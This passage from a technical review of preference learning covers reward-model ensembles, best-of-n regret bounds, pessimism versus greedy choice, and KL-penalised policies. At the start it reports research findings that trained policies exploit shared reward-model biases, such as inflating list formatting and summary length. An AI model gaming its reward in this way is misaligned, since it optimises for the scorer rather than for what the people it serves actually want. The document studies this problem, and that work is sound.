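- About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were in list format, for preferred and rejected replies alike. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones.
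- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so their scores showed no uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad replies in the training data, but that far from it they extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

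*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that is best for the average reward model. This reduces overoptimization if the reward models are unbiased, but if they share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward.

### What limits best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-$n$ for any pattern of errors. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on replies from the reference policy. Their bound, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, is

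$$\text{Regret}\ \lesssim\ \frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The coverage number $C$ measures how rare good replies are. If the policy to be matched picks evenly among the best 1% of replies, $C$ is 100.

The first term is the risk that no good reply is among the candidates, which falls as $n$ grows. The second is the loss caused by errors. The winner's squared error cannot exceed the sum of all the candidates' squared errors, which averages $n\varepsilon^2$, so the winner's typical error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. With normal errors it grows only like $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $n=100$, the winner is then overrated by about 1.25, compared with 5 in the worst case. The example with false scores comes close to the worst case. Its mean squared error is about 0.1, which gives a limit of 10 at $n=1{,}000$, and most winners there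 are overrated by about 10.

Even with the best $n$, the regret of best-of-$n$ can be as large as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that another rule can reduce this to the order of $\varepsilon$, which no rule can improve on. When $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times as large as $\varepsilon$.

InferenceTimePessimism samples replies and sets a threshold based on their scores. It accepts a reply with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the maximum possible score, and returns the first reply it accepts. If the threshold is 0.8 and the maximum is 1, a reply that scores 0.9 has a 50% chance of being accepted, so a rare reply with a falsely perfect score is only twice as likely to be accepted. A setting $\beta$ limits how much the rule can multiply any reply's original probability, whereas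 best-of-$n$ can multiply it by up to $n$, a limit that rises with every extra candidate.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 candidates from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the per cent change in accuracy relative to the unaided model, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-$n$ second. The columns are four reward models, ordered by size from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters.

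| Test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The new rule does better in eight of twelve cases and averages 2.6 points higher across all twelve, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new rule, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ for each case but kept $n$ at 8,192. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-$n$ would have done better with fewer candidates, because its accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew.

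The paper attributes the small differences to the fact that answers to these questions are simply right or wrong, a case where the theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal. Gains might be larger on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging complete proofs, but the experiments don't test this.

Changing the reward model mattered far more than changing the rule. On GSM8K, switching from OASST to Llama-RM raised plain best-of-$n$ from −5.6% to 12.1%, almost 18 points, while the largest gain from the new rule in any setting was 6.7 points. These corrections add little when the reward model is good, and a developer with a poor one would usually gain more by improving it, if the data allow.

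### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful strength of selection to the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s_u$, and a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt. The data say nothing about a reply that appears in no comparison, so its expected reward is just the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, no method can gain more than the best of about $2pM$ replies would offer. Moving a limited KL distance from the reference policy imposes a second limit. Together they give

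$$\text{gain}\ \le\ s_u\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy judgements. The best KL distance is then roughly $\ln(pM)$, so for best-of-$n$ the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows extremely slowly. If it follows $\sqrt{\ln M}$ exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

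Treating replies as unrelated is a strong simplification, since a reward model works by generalising from one reply to similar ones. The experiments still agree with the predicted shape. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled datasets of 600 to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. For each dataset, the researchers recorded the peak gold score across values of $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

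A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so it fits the data for this proxy about as well as the predicted curve. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Developers cannot calculate the best $n$ from this law, because they do not know $p$. They can look for the peak by collecting new human judgements of the replies selected at several values of $n$, as the researchers did with gold scores. The highest measured gain will again be slightly too high, because it is a maximum of noisy estimates. The reported peaks have the same bias, because the researchers used the same 128 prompts to choose $n$ and to measure the gain.

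## Actions that the preference data barely cover

The greedy policy tends to choose actions whose utilities are greatly overestimated, and errors tend to be largest where there are few comparisons. Limiting the number of candidate actions reduces this problem but ignores how well the data cover each one. Pessimism lowers an action's score more when the data determine that score less precisely. This can prevent a failure that greedy selection would still have with any amount of data, but the guarantee is useful only if the data cover at least one good action well.

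### Underestimation and overestimation

In a given state, let $\hat a$ be the greedy action and $a^*$ the best one. Adding and subtracting their estimates splits the regret into three parts:

$$u^*(a^*)-u^*(\hat a)=\underbrace{u^*(a^*)-\hat u(a^*)}_{\text{underestimation of }a^*}+\underbrace{\hat u(a^*)-\hat u(\hat a)}_{\text{at most }0}+\underbrace{\hat u(\hat a)-u^*(\hat a)}_{\text{overestimation of }\hat a}.$$

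The middle part cannot be positive because the greedy action has the highest estimate, so regret is at most the underestimation of the best action plus the overestimation of the chosen one. In the running example, A's estimate is 1.39 and B's is 2.20. If their true utilities are 1.39 and 1.00, the greedy choice of B has regret $0-0.81+1.20=0.39$, all of it due to overestimating B.

The optimizer's curse concerns only overestimation, because the data do not change which action is best. A single badly measured action can cause this overestimation even if the data determine the best action almost exactly.

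A valid lower bound removes the overestimation. Suppose every true utility lies within $b(a)$ of its estimate, and let $\tilde a$ be the action with the highest lower bound $L(a)=\hat u(a)-b(a)$. Then

$$u^*(\tilde a)\ \ge\ L(\tilde a)\ \ge\ L(a^*)\ \ge\ u^*(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

The regret of $\tilde a$ is therefore at most $2b(a^*)$, twice the error bar of the best action, and this bound doesn't depend on the error bars of the other actions. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this inequality as folklore and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem. The same steps with any other action $a$ in place of $a^*$ give a regret of at most $u^*(a^*)-u^*(a)+2b(a)$, so the regret is small if at least one nearly best action has a small error bar.

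The error bars must hold for all actions at once, because nobody knows in advance which action will rank first. Two independent 95% intervals both hold only 90% of the time. For $k$ actions and a failure probability of $\delta$, Xiao and colleagues use a width of $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ standard errors. With $\delta=5\%$, this is 2.7 for two actions and 4.5 for a thousand, so the bars widen only slowly as the number of actions grows.

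### Lower bounds in the running example

The approximate 95% intervals for the utilities of A (80 wins in 100) and B (9 wins in 10) have lower ends of 0.90 and 0.13. R's utility stays at 0, so a pessimistic policy, which selects the action with the highest lower end, selects A.

An exact binomial interval avoids the normal approximation and still works if B wins all ten comparisons. B's lower bound is 0.22 with nine wins and 0.81 with ten, while A's is 0.89, so no result over ten comparisons could put B ahead. The same applies to every weaker rival with ten comparisons, however many rivals there are. With ten such rivals, the greedy policy picked one over A about 80% of the time, but a pessimistic policy with exact 95% bounds would never do so.

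A pessimistic policy chooses the action with the highest minimum utility, which may not be the action with the lowest maximum regret. If both approximate intervals hold, A is worth between 0.90 and 1.88, and B between 0.13 and 4.26. Choosing A could then have regret as high as 3.36, if A is worth 0.90 and B 4.26. Choosing B could have regret of at most 1.75, if A is worth 1.88 and B 0.13. A decision-maker who wanted to minimise the maximum regret would therefore choose B, as the greedy policy does.

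### A counterexample with four actions

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem in which more data does not fix the greedy policy's errors. It has one state, four actions and linear utilities, with true weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third feature is zero for every action, and its weight is included only because the paper fixes the weights by requiring them to sum to zero. Annotators compare actions 1 and 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one.

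Action 2 is worth −1 and action 3 is worth 0, so action 2 wins their single comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the estimate of that weight is the largest value the model allows. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 2, which allows a first weight of about 1.36. The table shows the result for $n=10{,}000$ if action 2 has won and the other comparisons have given an estimate of 0.1 for the second weight.

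| Action | Features | Comparisons | True utility | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 9,999 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.38 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 10,000 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.48 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The greedy policy takes action 1, which is worth −0.9, when action 4 is worth 0.1, for a regret of 1. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 only make the estimate of the second weight more precise, so the regret is the same with a million comparisons as with a thousand.

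Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret of the greedy policy is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. In the published proof, they multiply the 0.26 chance of the unlucky label by a 0.5 chance that the other comparisons are typical and by a loss of 1, to get 0.13. They argue for the factor of 0.5 only when $n$ exceeds 500. For very large $n$, the chance that the other comparisons are typical is close to 1, and the expected regret approaches 0.27.

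Action 4 appears in no comparison, yet the data determine its position relative to action 3 well. The two differ by (0, 1, 0), and so do actions 1 and 2. Under the linear model, every comparison of actions 1 and 2 therefore also measures how far action 4 is above action 3. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that gap is 0.02. Actions 1 and 2 appear in nearly every comparison, but only one label links them to actions 3 and 4. Coverage therefore depends on whether the comparisons determine the gaps that matter for a decision, and counting how often each action appears can be misleading.

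The lower bounds in the table allow for this. If the first weight were −1.46, about the lowest value the model permits, action 2 would still win a single comparison 19% of the time. One win cannot rule that out, so the lower bounds of actions 1 and 2 are far below zero. Action 4 has a narrow interval and the highest lower bound, so a pessimistic policy picks it. With only 1,000 comparisons, action 4's lower bound would be slightly negative, and the policy would pick action 3 and lose 0.1.

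### The pessimistic estimator

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general method for linear utilities. With $x_i$ again standing for the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison $i$, let

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top},\qquad \|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}.$$

The size of an error in the weights, $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma$, is then the root-mean-square error in the utility gaps of the pairs that annotators compared. The method has four steps:

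1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, as the greedy policy does.
2. Form a confidence set of all permitted weights $\theta$ with $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f$. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the set bounded in directions that no comparison varied.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average utility that any weights in the set would give it.
4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

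The third step has a simple formula, because the minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid is its value at the centre minus a penalty. With $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the features of policy $\pi$ averaged over states, and $v$ for a reference vector, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^{\top}\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\big\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The penalty has the same form as the standard error of a utility gap. It applies to the average over states, so uncertainties in opposite directions in different states can partly cancel. This makes the rule less cautious than one that penalises each state separately.

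The radius that makes the set valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

$$f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the limits on features and weights permit, so it reflects how uninformative the most lopsided comparison could be. With the same probability, and again up to a constant,

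$$\text{Regret}\ \le\ f\,\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The proof applies the argument for lower bounds on single actions to whole policies. Only the features of the best policy appear in the result. In the counterexample with $v=0$ and negligible $\lambda$, the coverage factor that multiplies $f$ is about 1 for action 4, so the regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For action 2 the factor is $\sqrt n$, which cancels the shrinking radius, so more comparisons of the same kind do not reduce that action's penalty.

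Zhu and colleagues simulated the counterexample with between 10 and 500 comparisons, running each size 100 times. The weights converged as measured by $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$, but the greedy policy stayed poor, while the regret of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. The greedy policy can stay poor even as the weights converge because this measure averages over comparisons. If only one gap among 10,000 is wrong, by 2.36, the root-mean-square error is 0.024. Testing on fresh comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem either, since nearly all of them would be between actions 1 and 2. The simulation uses the problem built for the proof, so it does not show how often real preference data have this shape.

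The choice of reference vector $v$ can change the pessimistic policy. Any lower bound from comparisons is a bound on the gap to some reference, which was R in the running example. If B is the reference instead, B has a value of 0 and no uncertainty, while A has a lower bound of $-0.81-1.96\times1.08=-2.93$, so the pessimistic policy picks B. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy, but this is true only of the greedy policy, because the pessimistic policy's penalty depends on $v$. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data, which in the running example is R, since it took part in all 110 comparisons.

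### Fixed sample counts and the worst case

Xiao and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their setting the data are numerical rewards, not comparisons. There are $k$ actions with average rewards between 0 and 1, and action $i$ has $n_i$ noisy observations with sample average $\hat\mu_i$. They consider rules that pick the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

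With $\alpha=0$ the rule is greedy, with negative $\alpha$ it is pessimistic, and with positive $\alpha$ it is optimistic and favours actions with little data. (Optimism usually serves as a way to explore, which a fixed dataset rules out, but it makes a useful comparison.)

For fixed counts, no rule can guarantee a worst-case average regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. Every rule with $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, where $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ for a suitably small $\delta$, keeps this regret below a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$. Greedy, pessimistic and optimistic choice are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning their worst-case regret is almost as low as any rule can achieve.

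A case with two actions makes this less surprising. Suppose the data determine one action's value exactly but include only one observation of the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average regret when the rarely tried action is 0.1 worse or 0.1 better than the other, using $\alpha=\pm1.96$ for the cautious and hopeful rules.

| Rule | Rare action worse by 0.1 | Rare action better by 0.1 |
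|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Pessimistic | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| Optimistic | 0.097 | 0.002 |

Pessimism nearly always avoids the rare action, which is right in only one of the two cases. If both cases are equally likely, the average regret is 0.046 for the greedy rule and about 0.049 for the other two, consistent with the Bayesian argument for greedy choice. The logarithmic factor can also hide sizeable differences. If the average rewards can take any values between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret in this set-up is 0.17 for the greedy rule and 0.83 for the other two.

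### When each rule does well

Xiao and colleagues also bound the regret of each rule on individual problems. These bounds are small under different conditions:

- Pessimism needs one good action with many observations.
- Optimism needs a good action such that every worse action has many observations.
- The greedy rule needs a good action with many observations, and many observations of every worse action too.

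If the data contain many observations of some good actions and almost none of the bad ones, a pessimistic policy picks a good action, while an optimistic policy picks a bad one that the data are too sparse to rule out. If the data cover only the bad actions, the pessimistic policy picks one of them, and the optimistic policy picks a good action because the data have ruled out the bad ones.

Simulations with 100 actions confirmed that the exact regret follows this pattern, as the bounds do. The average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and each result averaged 500 runs. In two kinds of dataset, 30% of the observations came from a single action, either the best or the tenth best, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 99. With 10,000 observations, that action would have 3,000 and each of the others about 71. Pessimism had the lowest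 regret in both. In the other two kinds, either the best action or the ten best had very few observations. When only the best action was scarce, it received one observation in 10,000. Optimism had the lowest regret in both of these.

Another set of simulations measured how often each rule was best. With two actions, pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, with a random half or quarter of them well sampled, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100%. This is because a random selection of many actions almost certainly includes a good one but is very unlikely to include all the bad ones. The result assumes that how often an action appears is unrelated to how good it is. If a competent policy generated the data, the common actions should be better than average, which favours pessimism further.

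Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there are problems on which its regret is larger, by an arbitrarily large factor, than that of some other minimax-optimal rule. The proof uses a two-action problem and its mirror image, in which the actions swap places. The factor can be large even when both regrets are negligible. For example, suppose the first action is worth 1 and the second 0, with 100 observations of each. The greedy rule picks the wrong action with probability of about $8\times10^{-13}$. A rule that picks the first action unless the second leads by more than 0.1 is wrong with probability of about $4\times10^{-15}$, so the greedy rule's regret is about 200 times as large.

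### Reconciling the two results

The results are consistent because they cover different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues let any action be the best one, including the action with the fewest observations. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and it is useful only when that coverage is good. For problems with a coverage factor of at most $\Lambda$, they show that no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, a rate that pessimism achieves.

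Reversing the sign of the first weight in the four-action problem brings the two results together. Let the true weights be $(1,\,0.1,\,-1.1)$, so that action 1 is worth 1.1 and action 4 is still worth 0.1. Action 2 now wins the single comparison with action 3 in 73% of datasets. The greedy policy then correctly takes action 1, and otherwise takes action 4 and loses 1. Pessimism takes action 4 every time, because one comparison is never enough to establish that action 1 is good. With many comparisons of actions 1 and 2, the expected regrets are:

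| | Best action well covered | Best action poorly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 1.00 |

The guarantee for pessimism still holds in the right-hand column, but it gives no useful bound because the coverage factor of action 1 grows like $\sqrt n$.

Xiao and colleagues make the preference for pessimism precise by dividing a rule's regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is known. This difficulty is roughly one over the square root of the number of times the action appears in the data. By this measure pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the ratio for the greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit. Failure counts more heavily against a rule when the best action has plenty of data than when it has little. A hospital choosing among treatments it already uses may well accept this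 weighting, but a developer searching for replies better than any in the data has less reason to.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the coverage assumptions in work on learning from fixed datasets. The strongest requires that every action in every state can occur in the data. A similar one requires the data to cover whatever any policy might do. One of the weakest requires the data to cover what an optimal policy would do, and researchers introduced pessimism for that case.

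Lee and colleagues put greedy and pessimistic choice side by side for data in which a known policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated the actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned utilities on those actions, after removing the arbitrary constant in each state. Their bounds are

$$\text{Regret}(\text{greedy})\le2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}-1},\qquad \text{Regret}(\text{pessimistic})\le2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*-1}.$$

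Here $C^*$ is the average over states of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*\mid s)$, where $a^*$ is the best action. $C_{\text{all}}$ is the average over states of the largest $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ among actions that some utility function in the model would rank first. Both depend on inverse probabilities because an error of size $e$ on an action with probability $p$ adds only $pe^2$ to the mean squared error, so $e$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$.

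Suppose the best reply to a prompt has probability 1/4 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, another reply that might look best has probability 1/10,000, and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The upper bound is 0.035 for pessimism and 2.0 for greedy choice. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the greedy bound is uninformative. The greedy policy often does much better than its bound, because the errors need not be concentrated on the rare reply, but a low average error doesn't guarantee this.

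### What pessimism costs

The most direct drawback of pessimism is that it passes over good actions that are rare in the data. If B's true utility equals its estimate of 2.20, picking A loses 0.81 in utility. With the normal approximation, B's lower bound would still be below A's after 18 wins in 20 comparisons, but above it after 27 wins in 30. A reply that shares no features with anything in the data has no useful lower bound, so a pessimistic policy will never choose it over a reply with a proven record, however good the unfamiliar reply is.

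The width of the bounds is hard to set, but it decides the outcome here, because A overtakes B once the rule subtracts slightly more than one standard error. The theoretical width is of little practical use. If utility gaps can be as large as 5, then $1/\gamma$ is about 150. With three features, 10,000 comparisons, $\delta=5\%$ and negligible $\lambda$, the radius $f$ is about 3.7 times the unknown constant $C$, while the standard error of a well-measured gap is about 0.02. The worst-case theorem of Xiao and colleagues doesn't help either, because under it, every width up to $\beta$ is equally good.

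Lee and colleagues point to similar difficulties with their own version, which subtracts $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$ from the estimated value of each policy $\pi$. Here $C(\pi)$ is defined like $C^*$ but for the actions that $\pi$ takes. Their version requires knowing both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a bound on the error $\varepsilon$. When the model cannot represent the true utilities exactly, the bound has to include the resulting error, and a worst-case bound may be far too large. With a large enough overestimate of $\varepsilon$, the penalty outweighs the learned utilities and the policy takes the most common action in each state.

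Sequences of decisions add a further problem. If people judge actions by their long-run value $Q^*$, the data yield confidence bounds for $Q^*$. Zhu and colleagues note that good coverage then justifies the greedy policy without pessimism. With poor coverage, a pessimistic method would need a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy, which bounds on $Q^*$ do not provide. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound on $Q^*$ keeps the loss in each state below twice the error bar of the best action there. But the resulting policy may lead to states where even the best action has a wide error bar. Zhu and colleagues do not resolve this case. Their guarantee does extend to comparisons of whole sequences by total reward, if the effects of actions are known.

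Penalizing unfamiliar actions can also fail to protect against errors in the learned reward. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The recorded routes include 1–3–5, 1–4–6 and 2–4–5, where each number is a state. The true reward for the step from 4 to 5 is 2, but the learned reward is 3. As a result, an agent that plans step by step joins parts of two recorded routes into 1–4–5 and prefers it to 1–3–5, which is better. Every step of the new route occurs in the data, so a penalty for unfamiliar actions does not prevent this mistake.

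Tu and colleagues keep the policy close to complete recorded sequences with high estimated returns, and give learned action values more weight as training goes on. They also normalise the outputs of several reward models and average them. They report better results than competing methods on public benchmarks, but the method combines several changes, so these results do not isolate the value of guarding against reward errors.

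For neural networks, step 3 of the pessimistic estimator is rarely practical, because no simple formula gives the lowest utility over all networks consistent with the data. The theory is also weaker, because when Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear reward functions, it gains a term that depends on the curvature and does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. Their linear analysis assumes fixed features, but training a reward model usually changes the features too. Ensembles can stand in for a confidence set, although they miss errors that all members share. Another substitute, which Zhu and colleagues mention and developers already use, is a training term that keeps the policy close to the original language model and so within the range of replies that the data cover.

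## Random choice kept close to a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is easier than computing confidence bounds for a neural network. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that the resulting plug-in policy, which they call "greedy sampling", can still learn quickly from comparisons. Their proof depends on the policy's randomness, so it doesn't apply to the greedy policy.

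### The penalised objective and its solution

In a single state, the penalised value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat u(a)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\eta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta\hat u(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta\hat u(a)}.$$

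Solving this for $\hat u(a)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\ln Z-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi=\pi_\eta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\eta$ is the unique best policy.

In the running example, a uniform reference policy and $\eta=1$ give the same probabilities as Luce's choice model, with weights of 1, 4 and 9 for R, A and B. Other values of $\eta$ raise the weights to that power:

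| $\eta$ | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| 2 | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 1.7% | 98.3% |

As $\eta$ grows, the policy approaches the greedy policy, provided that the reference gives the top action $\hat a$ some probability. The greedy policy, which always takes $\hat a$, has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat a))$ from the reference. Since $\pi_\eta$ has at least as high a penalised value as the greedy policy, its average estimated utility falls short of the maximum by at most $\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat a))/\eta$. With three equally likely replies, this bound is $1.10/\eta$. If the top action is a long reply that the language model produces with probability $e^{-50}$, the bound is $50/\eta$, so a value of $\eta$ that makes the policy nearly greedy among three replies can leave it far from greedy among all possible texts.

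For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over all those texts, which nobody can compute directly. PPO approximates $\pi_\eta$ by sampling replies and rewarding each with its score minus a KL penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* describes. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that DPO leads to the same policy if the optimisation is exact.

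### Distance from the reference and uncertainty

Like the greedy policy, $\pi_\eta$ does not depend on the standard errors, but the penalty can act like pessimism when the reference policy gives more probability to replies that appear more often in the data. Suppose the reference picks replies in proportion to their number of appearances in the comparisons, which is 110 for R, 100 for A and 10 for B. With $\eta=1$ the weights are $110\times1$, $100\times4$ and $10\times9$, so the policy picks A 67% of the time, R 18% and B 15%. If annotators made a hundred times as many comparisons with the same win rates, it would be clear that B is better than A, yet the policy would not change. Even with the original ten comparisons involving B, any $\eta$ above 2.84 makes B more likely than A.

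*From Approximation to Emergence* advises moving the policy far enough to improve its behaviour but not so far that the learned reward becomes unreliable. KL divergence is only a rough guide to where that happens.

### Learning with the plug-in policy

The online algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse has four steps:

1. Start with the reference policy as the current policy.
2. For a random prompt, draw one reply from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and ask which is better.
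3. Refit the utilities to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Put the new estimates into the formula for $\pi_\eta$ to get the next policy, and return to step 2.

They measure penalised regret, the gap between the current policy's $J$ and the best policy's, both computed with the true utilities. The proof has two main ingredients.

One is a limit on how far any candidate policy can be from the reference. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, both $e^{\eta\hat u(a)}$ and $Z$ lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, and therefore

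$$e^{-\eta}\le\frac{\pi_\eta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\le e^{\eta}.$$

Every candidate policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so the data continue to cover all actions. The greedy policy violates this requirement because it gives all actions but one a probability of zero.

The other ingredient is that penalised regret depends on the square of the estimation error:

$$J(\pi^*_\eta)-J(\pi_\eta)\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat u(a)-u^*(a))^2\big],$$

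where $\pi^*_\eta$ is the best policy for the true utilities and $\pi'$ comes from utilities somewhere between the estimated and the true ones. Squares appear because $J$ is flat at its maximum, so a small shift in probabilities costs very little.

Suppose one of two replies is better by 0.1 but is estimated to be worse by 0.1. The greedy policy picks the worse reply and loses 0.1. With a uniform reference and $\eta=1$, the plug-in policy picks the better reply 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%, for a penalised regret of 0.005. If the true and estimated gaps were both half as large, the greedy policy would lose half as much, 0.05, while the penalised regret would fall to a quarter, 0.00125.

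After $t$ comparisons the squared error is typically of order $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\ln T$. If the regret in each round were proportional to the error itself, the terms would be of order $1/\sqrt t$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt t$ over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds the two sums are about 14 and 2,000.

Suppose the true utility function is one of $N$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total penalised regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of order

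$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\ln(NT/\delta).$$

The eluder dimension $d$ measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising after the model has fitted the earlier ones. The factor is $e^\eta$ in the theorem but $\eta e^{2\eta}$ at the end of the proof in the appendix. At $\eta=5$, the first is about 148 and the second about 110,000.

For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that the plug-in policy has a penalised regret of at most $\epsilon$ if the number of comparisons is at least

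$$6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\,\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the data required, whereas under the usual $1/\epsilon^2$ rate the requirement would quadruple. Pessimistic methods had already achieved the $1/\epsilon$ rate, but they require a computationally intensive optimisation over a confidence set.

The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 when the data have the same distribution as the reference policy's replies. In that case, with 1,000 candidates, $\delta=5\%$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula requires about 119,000 comparisons at $\eta=1$ and 1.8 billion at $\eta=5$. The paper describes its coverage condition as covering a single policy, which is the reference, so the data must cover every reply the reference might give. In the four-action counterexample to the greedy policy, no comparison includes action 4, so with a uniform reference $C$ is infinite and the theorem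 gives no guarantee.

### Preferences without utilities

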